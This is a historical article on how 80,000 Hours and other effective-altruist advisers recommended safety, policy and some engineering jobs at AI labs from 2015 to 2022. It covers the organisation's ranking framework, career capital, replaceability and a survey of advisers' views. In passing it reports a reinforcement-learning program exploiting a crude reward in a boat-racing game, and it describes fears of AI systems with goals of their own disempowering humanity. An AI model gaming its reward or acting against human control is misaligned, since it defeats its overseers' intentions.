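# 80,000 Hours and effective-altruist career advice on jobs at AI labs, 2015–2022

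## 80,000 Hours, the AI labs and the career question

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Between 2015 and 2022, 80,000 Hours and other EA advisers encouraged some of their readers to take jobs at AI labs, the organisations building the most capable AI systems. They mostly had safety and policy jobs in mind, but sometimes also recommended ordinary engineering jobs at the labs as a way to gain skills and influence. Critics objected that this advice sent able people to help build the technology the advisers feared.

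They feared a catastrophe on the largest scale, which people in the field call existential. 80,000 Hours (2026) says in its current strategy, for example, that AI systems with goals of their own might disempower humanity, or that people might use AI to stage coups or design extremely powerful weapons. Humanity could then die out or lose the ability to shape its own future.

### Who gives the advice

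80,000 Hours grew out of a lecture that Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill gave to just over twenty people in February 2011, when both were at Oxford and wondering what to do with their own careers. About six of the listeners went on to make big changes to their careers, Todd recalled in Wiblin, Harris and Todd's *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (2020), an episode of the organisation's podcast. Volunteers ran the project for a year, first as High Impact Careers and briefly as 70,000 Hours, and it took on full-time staff in 2012. The name refers to the rough number of hours in a career, based on 40 years of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week.

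In its early years, the public knew 80,000 Hours mainly for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. Todd says the founders never thought this was typically the best option. From about 2015 the organisation shifted its emphasis to jobs that tackle a problem directly, and the advice about AI labs dates from this later period. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016.

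Todd was still chief executive when he recorded the podcast episode in November 2019. Howie Lempel held the post in 2022, when the research analyst Benjamin Hilton published the organisation's long article on AI risk. Niel Bowerman is now chief executive and Todd is president, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. The organisation's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

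In notes to its December 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours said it was targeting talented graduates aged 20 to 40. Online, it offered them a career guide, profiles of global problems, career reviews, a podcast and a job board. In person, advisers helped selected readers choose between options and introduced them to people in the field, and staff also headhunted for specific vacancies. The job board was itself a form of advice, since listing a vacancy suggests that somebody should apply for it. One redesign increased the number of vacancies listed from about 20 to over 100, and the board became one of the five most popular pages on the site.

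Readers typically spent several years with the articles before changing career plans, but almost all of the most valuable changes that 80,000 Hours tracked involved some personal contact, either with its staff or with the wider community. This makes the advice harder to reconstruct, because the articles and podcasts are public but the one-to-one conversations, which may have mattered more, are not.

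The 2018 notes also show how 80,000 Hours measured its success. Staff scored each change of career plan at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how much extra good they expected from it, and could also give negative scores. One of their examples of a 100-point change, the second-highest level, was becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They had originally meant 100 points to correspond very roughly to between $1 million and $10 million of value.

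### How it rates problems

80,000 Hours tells people to choose a problem first and a job second. It compares problems on three factors, plus a fourth, personal fit, that depends on the individual. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the three factors scale, neglectedness and solvability; the 2026 strategy calls the same three importance, neglectedness and tractability.

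Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, or some given share of it. Neglectedness is how few people and resources are already at work on it. Solvability is how easy progress would be, and in February 2017 80,000 Hours (2017) gave it a number: the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve. With definitions like these the factors multiply:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra person)

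The middle quantities cancel, which leaves the good that one more person does. Suppose doubling the effort would solve 10% of a problem. If 100 people work on it, one more is a 1% increase and solves about 0.1% of the problem, whereas if 10,000 do, one more solves about 0.001%. AI does well by this measure because the possible losses are so large and the field is so small. Even in 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that only a few thousand people worked in it, compared with millions on conventional social issues. The inputs are mostly judgement, though, and 80,000 Hours itself has urged caution in interpreting the results.

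The formula is hard to apply to the labs because it counts extra people working on the problem. An engineer who makes a lab's models more powerful might be doing that, or might be making the problem bigger, and deciding which requires information from outside the framework.

80,000 Hours kept a list of "priority paths", the careers it ranked highest for impact, for the second step of going from problems to jobs. Todd complained in the podcast that people took such rankings too literally. He described them as a way to brainstorm options, which each person should then check against their own circumstances.

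### The labs

Four organisations matter for the period.

- **DeepMind.** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.
- **Google Brain.** This was a research team inside Google, started in 2011. Its researchers helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google merged it with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.
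- **OpenAI.** It opened in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, and added a profit-making arm in 2019. It built the GPT series of language models and released ChatGPT in November 2022.
- **Anthropic.** A group of former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. It makes the Claude models.

80,000 Hours published a full review of jobs at leading AI labs in 2023 and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the top three. Each employed safety researchers as well as people working to improve the systems.

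### The ideas behind the argument

**Career capital** is anything that puts a person in a better position to have an impact later, such as skills, connections, credentials and savings. An engineer who spends three years training large models at a lab leaves with knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, a well-known name on the CV and contacts in the field. 80,000 Hours also counts character as career capital, and character can weaken. This danger is usually called value drift, a gradual change in a person's aims or beliefs under the influence of the people around them.

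**Replaceability** is the degree to which someone else would do the same job as well. The standard illustration, from 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon seems to have saved 100 lives, but another surgeon would probably have taken the job otherwise, so the true difference is smaller. In the article, 80,000 Hours placed less weight on replaceability than it had before, because skilled jobs often go unfilled when a good candidate turns them down, in which case taking the job makes a large difference. It also warned against using replaceability to dismiss the direct harm that a job does.

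Replaceability applies to both the harm and the good that people do by working at AI labs. If someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job, an engineer adds little to the danger and a safety researcher adds little to safety. Someone who wants to count the good and discount the harm has to show that the two cases differ, for instance because safety researchers are scarcer.

A field is **talent-constrained** when a shortage of suitable people holds it back more than a shortage of money. 80,000 Hours urged readers in 2015 to fill gaps in talent before gaps in funding. It gave AI safety as an example, because donors were ready to give more but there were not enough people to fund. The blog post *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* collects this and later statements, including a 2019 survey in which EA organisations rated their talent constraint at 3 out of 5 and their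 funding constraint at 1. These ratings are employers' own impressions, and they are compatible with many people applying for every post if few of them are suitable.

Last, there is the distinction between **capabilities work**, which makes AI systems better at tasks, and **safety work**, which tries to make them do what people intend and to prevent catastrophe. Alignment research is the technical core of safety work. Plenty of work is both. For example, training a language model to follow instructions is a step towards controlling it and also makes it a much better product. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours called the distinction "extremely fuzzy" and admitted to a somewhat poor record of predicting which research would help safety.

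A job title is an even weaker guide to how someone's work affects the risk. A "non-safety role" here means any lab job outside the safety, policy and security teams, such as general research engineering. A safety researcher may accidentally speed up AI capabilities, and a general engineer may spend years on work that doesn't affect the risk.

### The question

The career question is whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job at a company building it, and whether the answer changes if the job is not in safety.

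A job at a lab has to be compared with whatever else the person could do, such as a PhD, a post in government or a place at an organisation that does only safety research. The case for a safety job can rest on the work itself, which is supposed to reduce the risk. The case for a non-safety job usually has to rest on career capital that the person later puts to good use, or on influence over the lab, and these benefits have to outweigh whatever the work adds to dangerous capabilities in the meantime. It therefore depends more on whether one more engineer speeds up progress, and whether people who join to learn actually move to safety work afterwards or change the lab from within.

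### Pages that change after their date

80,000 Hours edits its articles in place, so an article from 2017 or 2018 may contain sentences from 2021 or 2023. This practice is deliberate and sensible for readers choosing a career. When Wiblin and colleagues released the episode with Todd, they warned listeners that the organisation's page of key ideas would keep changing, and told them to follow the page wherever the two conflicted. 80,000 Hours also updated its June 2023 review of lab jobs in May 2024, after a year of events that had made staff more concerned about such jobs, as Koehler explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024).

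Changes to 80,000 Hours' articles make the history of its advice harder to trace. Old wording can be dated most safely from sources that stay fixed, such as a recording, an annual review, or a copy that staff posted at the time on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. For example, a forum copy of the 2023 labs review preserves the text from before the rewrite. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* helps a little by marking articles by month as "First published" or "Updated", but it doesn't show which sentences changed.

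Details in the text can also rule out dates. A sentence that mentions Anthropic can't come from 2018, even if the page is dated 2018. But a sentence without such details could come from any version. If a piece of advice appears only on a live page first published in 2018, we can conclude only that 80,000 Hours gave it at some point between 2018 and the latest edit.

It is also not always clear whose view an article expresses. Hilton wrote that the 2022 article on AI risk mainly gave his own views, though the website director and the chief executive broadly agreed with its conclusions. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours staff concede that they were slow to settle what counts as a "house view" rather than an author's own, and that they were still working on it in 2023.

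### The anonymous survey

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which Hilton compiled, is the best single record of how informed people disagreed. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to help prevent an AI-related catastrophe should be "open to roles that also advance AI capabilities" or should avoid them. The article prints the eleven replies it received in full, with minor edits for clarity. The replies range from refusing nearly all such roles to the view that people in EA worry too much about speeding up capabilities.

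80,000 Hours picked the 22 people because it thought they were the best informed and already knew they held a range of views. The replies are therefore a good guide to which arguments were in circulation, but not to how many people believed them, because a count of replies for and against would mostly reflect how the panel was picked. Half of the panel did not reply, and nobody outside 80,000 Hours can tell whether they differed from the rest. 80,000 Hours thought the 11 who replied were "likely a reasonable representation" of the range of views in the wider group, which seems fair as a claim about range. Because the replies were anonymous, readers also can't see which respondents worked at a lab and so had a reason to defend working there.

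The survey question covered roles that advance capabilities at any employer. It would include a job improving models at a small start-up but might not include a safety job at OpenAI. The survey therefore bears most directly on non-safety jobs.

The original appeared no later than October 2022. The Portuguese translation, Hilton's *Conselhos anônimos* (2022), has that publication date, which could be the date of either the original or the translation. A bookshop dates the audio version, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* (2023), to 20 January 2023.

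Details in the replies narrow the dates further. One reply gives a figure for NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference held that December, and another alludes to *Don't Look Up*, a film released the same month. A third refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a future model. The respondents most likely wrote between December 2021 and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside the field had used a language model.

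The English version of the survey article has also changed since then, and now includes a statement that 80,000 Hours used the replies to help write its review of lab jobs. The statement was evidently added later, because the Portuguese version lacks it and the review came out only in June 2023. Since the review drew on the replies, it and the survey are not independent sources. The review repeats one respondent's warning about the psychological effect of a workplace almost word for word, so where the two agree, they may both be reporting one person's opinion.

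## Why safety and policy jobs at AI labs were ranked near the top

The case for taking a safety or policy job at an AI lab had four premises: advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and very few people were working to prevent one; the field had more money than people able to use it; a handful of labs would probably build the most advanced systems; and someone working on safety or policy inside one of those labs could affect how the systems turned out. 80,000 Hours developed this case gradually between 2015 and 2018, and at first it hardly singled out the labs.

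### Research first, 2015–2016

The earliest piece was a career review of "AI risk research", as the field was then called. Staff summarised it in 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015). They had spoken to academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that took up the problem in the early 2000s. They deferred to others, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on whether the problem was important. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before.

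Industry was one of three places to do the research, alongside academia and nonprofits. Some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, had more trouble finding researchers they wanted than raising money. Staff added that this was a new problem and that funds might become scarce again. They also warned of some professional risk, because the wider academic community did not yet respect the field. However, they thought that anyone who left could find a good job elsewhere, especially in technology.

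80,000 Hours published its first profile of the AI problem in April 2016. The announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), put total funding for research on the risk at well under $10 million a year. Staff thought the main opportunity was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics.

That August, *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) turned this into a course of study. Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who joined DeepMind soon afterwards, told undergraduates to take the harder mathematics courses, publish a paper before finishing a master's degree and then get a PhD, which he called "usually a prerequisite" for a research job. He advised them to become expert in machine learning first and turn to safety in the last year or two of the doctorate. His list of groups to approach ends with DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and Facebook's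 AI lab, after fifteen academic groups.

### The 2017 profile

Wiblin, then 80,000 Hours' director of research, wrote a much fuller profile of the problem in 2017. He placed AI in the top tier of problems to work on and scored it on the organisation's three factors.

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years |
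| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% |

Elsewhere in the profile he put spending on AI safety more exactly at $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015. He estimated that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI, and that fewer than 100 people worked directly on making it safe.

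These estimates imply a very large benefit per person. If doubling the effort removes 1% of a risk that is itself between 1% and 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls by between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. If doubling means adding 100 people, each accounts for a hundredth of that fall, or between one in a million and one in 100,000. For a catastrophe that killed everyone alive in 2017, about 7.5 billion people, that would be equivalent to saving 7,500 to 75,000 lives. Few other careers could come close, which is why these jobs ranked near the top. But the benefit is proportional to the guess about solvability, so it would be zero if extra researchers achieved nothing, and Wiblin himself wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

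Wiblin went through the main objections. Some critics thought that machines more capable than people were a long way off. The economist Robin Hanson expected them to arrive gradually and to be controlled by many different actors, so that no single one would gain enough power to do great damage. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that people could build AI as a passive tool rather than an agent, but by 2017 he had changed his mind and represented one of the field's largest funders. Wiblin's general reply was that people don't need to be certain of a fire to buy insurance. To the objection that it was too early to start, he answered that surveys of computer scientists suggested a chance of around 10% that human-level AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years.

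Of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, 29 answered the survey he described in most detail, so it was weak support for a specific number. But the insurance argument doesn't need much precision. It requires only that the risk isn't negligible and that guarding against it is worth giving up whatever else the reader could have done with their career.

Wiblin also conceded the practical objection that few people could do the technical research. As a rough test, he suggested asking whether someone could complete a PhD at one of the top 20 computer science programmes. For others he recommended policy research, or operations and management jobs at the same organisations, where about half the staff did something other than research.

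The profile ended with a list of the ten most significant organisations in the field, "all of which would be good places to work". DeepMind came first, as probably the largest and most advanced group developing general machine intelligence, and shared its entry with Google Brain. The list also included OpenAI, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and several university centres. Wiblin gave DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of technology companies that employed safety researchers, and counted both among the key centres for long-term policy research. He did not say which jobs at the labs he meant.

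### Why be inside a lab

Researchers could also study safety at universities, but Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a reason to prefer the labs in a podcast interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said that people at OpenAI generally believed you had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that a lab at the forefront would be better able to build safety into the final system. OpenAI then had about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks.

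Amodei distrusted long, uncheckable chains of reasoning about future machines. He preferred to find a problem that would matter in a very powerful system, look for a small version of it in a current one, and run experiments. Such experiments require up-to-date models and a lot of computing power. He thought the industrial labs had more computing power and talent, though he admitted he was biased.

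His main example was a paper that he, Christiano, Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a few weeks before. It concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A programmer can easily write a reward for winning at Go, but not for holding a good conversation. If the reward is crude, the program may exploit it. One program in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. In the new method, a person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with a few hundred choices, which took about half an hour.

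Amodei also hoped that the collaboration would help people at the leading labs get to know each other, making the labs less likely to race to deploy their systems before making them safe. On this view, a safety researcher could influence other labs as well as their own.

Amodei acknowledged that none of the work might matter. The final systems could be so different that the experiments had no bearing on them, and some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm. The claim that people at a leading lab would get to build safety into the final system was a prediction about how companies would behave, and nobody could test it in 2017. Amodei had been at OpenAI for a year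 when he made it.

The argument for policy jobs was similar. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Brundage wrote in 2017 as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, defined AI policy as the way society makes decisions about AI, including decisions by companies as well as governments. Brundage thought the work was urgent because solutions would take a long time to implement, because some questions would be easier to settle before powerful interests had fixed their positions, and because nobody could rule out sudden advances. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. Most dealt with nearer-term issues, such as driverless cars and drones.

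Brundage expected private companies and nonprofits to keep driving AI progress for at least the near future, so he put Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI high on the list of places to work for anyone who wanted to put policy ideas into action. He also expected seniority to matter, because people near the top of a large AI company or a government would set policy as the technology matured.

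He had several reservations. It wasn't clear where it would be best to end up, and carrying out long-term policies probably wouldn't become critical for years, so many people would do better to spend that time gaining experience. Well-meant policy work could also backfire. For example, telling officials that AI would give them an advantage over rivals might start an arms race, and poor analysis might discredit the field. Wiblin's profile gives the same warning in nearly the same words, so the two count as one judgement. The live version of the guide also limits its endorsement of DeepMind and OpenAI to certain teams, but that wording may have been added after 2017.

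### More money than suitable people

By 2017 the tentative 2015 remark about hiring had become central to the argument. Wiblin wrote that technical safety research had surplus funding but too few researchers, and that the problem was "primarily talent constrained". Amodei said that plenty of people in AI cared about safety, and that the limiting factor was very strong machine-learning talent.

Leike made the same point more strongly on the podcast in March 2018, in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He thought technical safety was so much shorter of talent than of funding that he wouldn't worry about putting more money into it. His team at DeepMind wanted to hire more people with a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience, but could not find enough who were also keen to work on safety.

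This shortage removed the worry about replaceability, because a suitable person who took an unfilled post would not displace anyone. It was also why 80,000 Hours now preferred that people work on AI directly. Wiblin still thought earning to give was reasonable for those who didn't fit the other roles, because groups such as MIRI couldn't get ordinary academic grants.

The evidence came almost entirely from employers, as it did in the 2019 survey of EA organisations. Amodei ended his interview by inviting applications to OpenAI and DeepMind. He also said that OpenAI did not lower its machine-learning standard for people who wanted to work on safety, so most readers may have had little chance of helping to fill the gap.

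The advice also drew on a small circle of people. Leike wrote the syllabus, was one of the experts Wiblin consulted for the 2017 profile, and commented on Brundage's guide. Wiblin also consulted Brundage for the profile and commented on his guide. This overlap was hard to avoid with fewer than 100 people in the field, and it doesn't make any of them wrong. But the profile, the guide and the podcasts are closer to one body of opinion than to several independent assessments.

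### The list of August 2018

80,000 Hours brought its conclusions together in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (August 2018). Staff posted a summary, *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, on the EA Forum the next month under the account name 80000_Hours. The advice now included a step between choosing problems and choosing a job, in which readers would work out what was holding back progress on each problem and look for careers that would relieve those bottlenecks.

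Ten priority paths followed, with AI policy and strategy first and technical AI safety research second. The lower-ranked paths included grantmaking, work at effective-altruist organisations, biological risk, expertise on China and, in ninth place, earning to give through quantitative trading. AI labs appeared as leading employers for the first two paths rather than as a path of their own. People could also follow either path at a university or think tank, or pursue policy work in government.

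Staff described all ten as "extremely competitive" and recommended them as options to test if there was a chance of a good fit.

Readers were responding to this advice by then. A speaker at EA Global, the movement's main conference, said in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that over the previous couple of years quite a few people had considered moving into AI or had already made large career changes. But AI was more prominent in careers advice than in the movement's opinions or spending. In surveys, most members did not name AI as the top priority, and only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to reducing risks from it.

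### Six weeks or six years

Until late 2018, the standard route to a technical safety job was through a PhD. Daniel Ziegler's story did the most to change that. He told it in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, November 2018), alongside Catherine Olsson, a Google Brain engineer who had previously worked at OpenAI. Olsson also wrote a companion manual with 80,000 Hours staff, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), which describes what Ziegler did almost day by day.

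Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT and won a place on Stanford's machine-learning PhD programme with almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, had no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference, and had been through a health scare over a genetic test, which was a false alarm. He took a couple of months off and decided he would rather build things. Then he asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare for a job there.

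On Amodei's advice, he spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning with a housemate. They started with a list of about 50 key papers compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team, and got through 20 to 30 of them. Each paper took perhaps an hour and a half to read and half an hour to discuss, so the papers took at most 60 hours in total, or about a quarter of the six weeks if they worked 40 hours a week.

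Most of the rest went on rebuilding a handful of the algorithms from the papers and getting them to work. Some of these algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring, while others directly adjust the program's behaviour towards whatever earns more. The two of them spent between two and ten days on each, testing it first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. When an algorithm half worked, they reread the code for mistakes and measured things like how random the program's choices were, instead of just trying different settings. They worked on one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published version, which meant copying details as small as how that version rescaled its inputs.

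By the end of his preparation, Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into running code, the skill OpenAI wanted to see in interviews. OpenAI hired him as a research engineer on its safety team, and MIRI also made him an offer. His only regret about how he prepared was not spending a little more time on the fundamentals.

The podcast page compares the six weeks with the six years that a PhD might have taken, which is somewhat unfair. Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT and had done research good enough to get him into Stanford. A PhD also trains people to choose their own research questions, whereas he was joining a team that already had an agenda, and he said that being able to rely on other people's thinking was part of the attraction. He had hoped to do useful safety research during the PhD too, so those years would not have been only preparation. And the podcast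 featured him because he had succeeded, while nobody counted the people who spent six weeks in the same way and didn't get a job.

Still, Ziegler and Olsson both expected that others could follow the path, because some safety problems had reached the stage where progress needed more people to build things. Ziegler's team, which had grown to six, had just advertised for a general software engineer with no machine-learning experience, to do jobs such as making a website to collect people's judgements for training or speeding up the team's experiments. Olsson added that other problems were still so unformed that you couldn't "just throw a software engineer on" them.

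According to the manual, some readers might be ready to apply at once for posts that did not require machine learning. They would need a technical degree or comparable experience, enough skill to pass a Google software interview, an interest in safety and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI, MIRI and a research nonprofit called Ought all had such vacancies. For posts that required machine learning, including several at DeepMind, Olsson recommended at least 200 hours of focused practice modelled on Ziegler's. She suggested writing to the team before starting, so that its manager could point out anything not worth learning.

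### Engineers after 2018

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, argued in a 2021 post that a shortage of good engineers was limiting safety work there and at other organisations. 80,000 Hours cited Jones in a note it added to Olsson's manual in February 2022. It wrote that the need for software engineers in safety seemed even greater than in 2018, and that people could enter the field with less knowledge of AI safety than the manual implied.

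80,000 Hours' standing advice on the path, the *AI safety researcher career review*, treats engineering as a good alternative for people who don't want to be research scientists. Engineers have less say over the goals of the research, but the reviewers think it still matters that they care about safety. They expect engineers who do to prioritise better because they understand what the research is for, to be more motivated, to shift the culture around them towards safety, and to be able to take their skills to other safety projects later. The rest of the case, including the shortage of people relative to funding, had barely changed since 2017. The aim was to get a job at a leading safety research centre, in industry, academia or a nonprofit, and eventually to lead research.

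80,000 Hours had by then advised over 100 people on this path, and several of them worked at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. That was a modest share, though many of the others may still have been studying. The reviewers told readers to ask whether they had a reasonable chance of getting one of the top jobs, because they expected the people in those jobs to do most of the important research.

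For readers who already knew the field, 80,000 Hours' first recommendation was an external step-by-step guide published by Charlie Rogers-Smith in 2022. The guide distinguishes several types of alignment work, helps readers choose between them, and then covers how to train.

The reviewers still named a PhD in machine learning as the usual first step for researchers, because DeepMind and the academic centres were likely to require one. A reader questioned this in a comment under the EA Forum copy, writing that several people, including Leike, had suggested it was becoming less true. Leike had called a PhD usually a prerequisite in his 2016 syllabus. The reader also asked 80,000 Hours to say more about what a student gives up by starting a PhD when powerful AI might arrive soon.

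## Why some advisers also backed non-safety jobs

People who wanted to learn machine learning without spending years on a PhD could try to learn it in any job they could get at an AI lab. Some advisers thought this was worthwhile even for people whose only aim was to reduce the risk from AI. They argued that engineers could later use the skills they learned in safety work, that people who cared about safety could influence a lab from any team, and that some work classed as capabilities research would turn out to help with safety.

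The strongest argument for non-safety jobs is that the safety field was far smaller than the capabilities field. Fewer than 100 people worked directly on safety in 2017, so an engineer who spent a few years on capabilities and then moved to safety would add very little to capabilities and perhaps 1% to the safety field. Even someone who thought capabilities work was harmful could accept that trade. The argument fails if the engineer never moves to safety and never changes anything at the lab, or if one good engineer at a leading lab contributes much more to capabilities than the average person in a field of thousands.

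### Learn at a lab, then move to safety

80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) ends with a fallback for readers who could not yet get a safety job. They could look for a job in which to "gain relevant experience, and transition to a safety position later", such as non-safety research engineering at an industry lab or a one-year fellowship or residency at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber or Microsoft.

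Olsson expected the non-safety engineering jobs to be harder to get than jobs on safety teams, which makes them an odd fallback. Someone rejected by a safety team for weak machine learning skills would probably be rejected for those jobs too. The advice makes more sense for people who were skilled enough but had found no suitable vacancy.

On the podcast, Olsson suggested to Wiblin and Harris that an easier option was to take an ordinary software job at any organisation that did machine learning, even if it wasn't a leading lab. People who came to the subject through effective altruism, perhaps by reading *Superintelligence*, often had examples in mind that were far removed from the systems companies were building. Working close to those systems would help make their examples more realistic.

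The argument assumes that the skills transfer to safety work, and the evidence for this is decent. Olsson told readers not to worry about safety while they were learning, because well-known standard algorithms would probably teach them more. The argument also assumes that people learn something at a lab that they couldn't learn more easily elsewhere. That was doubtful in 2018, since Ziegler had prepared by studying with a housemate for six weeks. It was more plausible by 2022, because few people outside the labs could train the largest models.

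The fullest defence came from a respondent to 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey who wished the labs would slow down. The respondent said that people early in their careers "should probably go for it" if they could get a technical job at a lab, as a machine-learning engineer or researcher, and expected it to suit them better than their other options. The respondent thought that what junior staff learn probably does more good than their capabilities work does harm, and that this could be true even if such work is fairly harmful. The respondent would probably reconsider if they were highly confident that capabilities work was extremely bad, especially if a month's progress in capabilities did much more harm than a month's progress in alignment did good.

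The same respondent did not extend this to every job at a lab. Some jobs, usually senior ones, greatly advance capabilities but teach little that a safety project could use, such as raising money for a lab or hyping its results. The respondent thought people should avoid these jobs unless they really backed the lab and shared its views on safety and values. The respondent also thought people should ask about the safety team before settling for a general job, since they could often steer a role towards safety.

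Even junior engineers risked staying too long. In the respondent's experience, people at the labs tended to believe, or come to believe, that alignment would be fairly easy, partly because that was convenient and partly because their colleagues thought so. Engineers could keep getting promoted and never move to safety work. The respondent preferred that people spend part of their careers at the labs and part elsewhere, for instance at a safety-only nonprofit such as Redwood Research. Another respondent supported learning on the job only for people who kept friends who worried about AI risk and continued to read about it.

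The career-capital argument doesn't apply to someone who already has a good safety offer. Todd told Wiblin and colleagues in 2019 that readers had come away from 80,000 Hours thinking they should start in consulting or another prestigious corporate job. He had seen people who could have gone straight to a leading think tank on AI policy consider working at the accounting firm PwC first. He thought they should go into policy at once, since that would also give them better career capital. By the same reasoning, an engineer with an offer from a lab's safety team shouldn't spend two years on its products first.

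Wiblin had ranked the options for policy careers similarly in 2017. He listed a job at a company already developing AI, such as Google, as one way to prepare for a senior policy post. But he advised people who were already qualified to go directly into research on AI strategy, and others to try to work on nearer-term AI policy. If neither was possible, they should take whatever job built their skills, network and credibility the most, and wait. He warned that risks from AI were a small part of what most such employers did, so people might gain expertise or connections that were of no use.

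### Change the lab from inside

In their career review of AI safety research, 80,000 Hours staff wrote that people who understood the problem could also be useful on a lab's other research teams, where they could promote concern for safety in general, especially if they became managers with influence over the lab's priorities. Wiblin had made a similar suggestion in 2017, to rise through an organisation such as Google or the US military and promote concern for AI safety there. He pointed out that people who did this could probably spend only a fraction of their time promoting safety. He also classed it as advocacy, which he thought could easily do harm.

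This works only if colleagues listen, the lab's leaders are willing to change course, and the person keeps caring about safety through years of other work. It suits someone who is very good at the job and likely to be promoted. One survey respondent would support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior.

The argument that staff can gain influence at a lab is hard to reconcile with the career-capital argument, which is strongest for junior technical staff and weakest for some senior jobs. A new engineer can't get both benefits at once. They might learn first and gain influence later, but that means staying at the lab, and under the career-capital argument they shouldn't stay too long.

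Another of 80,000 Hours' respondents thought the EA community worried too much about speeding up capabilities. The respondent considered this bad, all else being equal, but said that one engineer or researcher usually made little difference. The benefits could easily outweigh this harm, since the employee would gain career capital and might help the organisation do better safety research and become more influential.

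The respondent attached two conditions. The first was that employees pay attention to what the company does, ask colleagues to explain the thinking behind it, and speak up when they are unhappy. They should still spend at least 95% of their working time on doing the job well, because criticism carries far more weight from a high performer. The remaining time, about two hours in a 40-hour week, could matter because employees are part of an organisation's "conscience". Anyone performing badly should concentrate on improving, or leave, rather than argue about company strategy. The second condition was that employees avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it too hard to move to a job more exclusively about doing good, and keep asking themselves whether they could still move.

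Those are demanding conditions for someone on a high salary, and they apply to the whole time the person spends at the lab.

Another respondent focused more on how the labs treated each other than on how employees affected their own lab. This respondent thought the main thing people could affect was whether the first two to five labs to develop transformative AI could deal with each other, and with the public, in good faith. Those labs would need enough trust to agree on and enforce norms that prevented many smaller labs from forming, because one of the smaller labs might do something rash. On this view, working on capabilities at a large lab is probably good on balance if the person builds that trust.

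The respondent considered a case in which an employee, without deceiving anyone, causes Lab A to lower by 1% its estimate of the chance that Lab B would turn against it after getting transformative AI first. The respondent thought this would be a significant contribution and probably enough to justify the job. A 0.1% reduction might be too small, while 10% would be more than enough. The respondent did not say whether 1% meant one percentage point or a hundredth of the lab's current estimate, and it is hard to see how an employee could measure either.

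The respondent said that people who couldn't judge whether they were helping in this way should probably stay out of capabilities research in any setting. That would rule out many junior engineers. The respondent also thought that an employee with an idea that could bring AGI forward by six months should probably not share it, but was relaxed about basic capabilities work at small labs, as long as it did not advance the state of the art or undercut larger labs that were trying to stop harmful technology from spreading.

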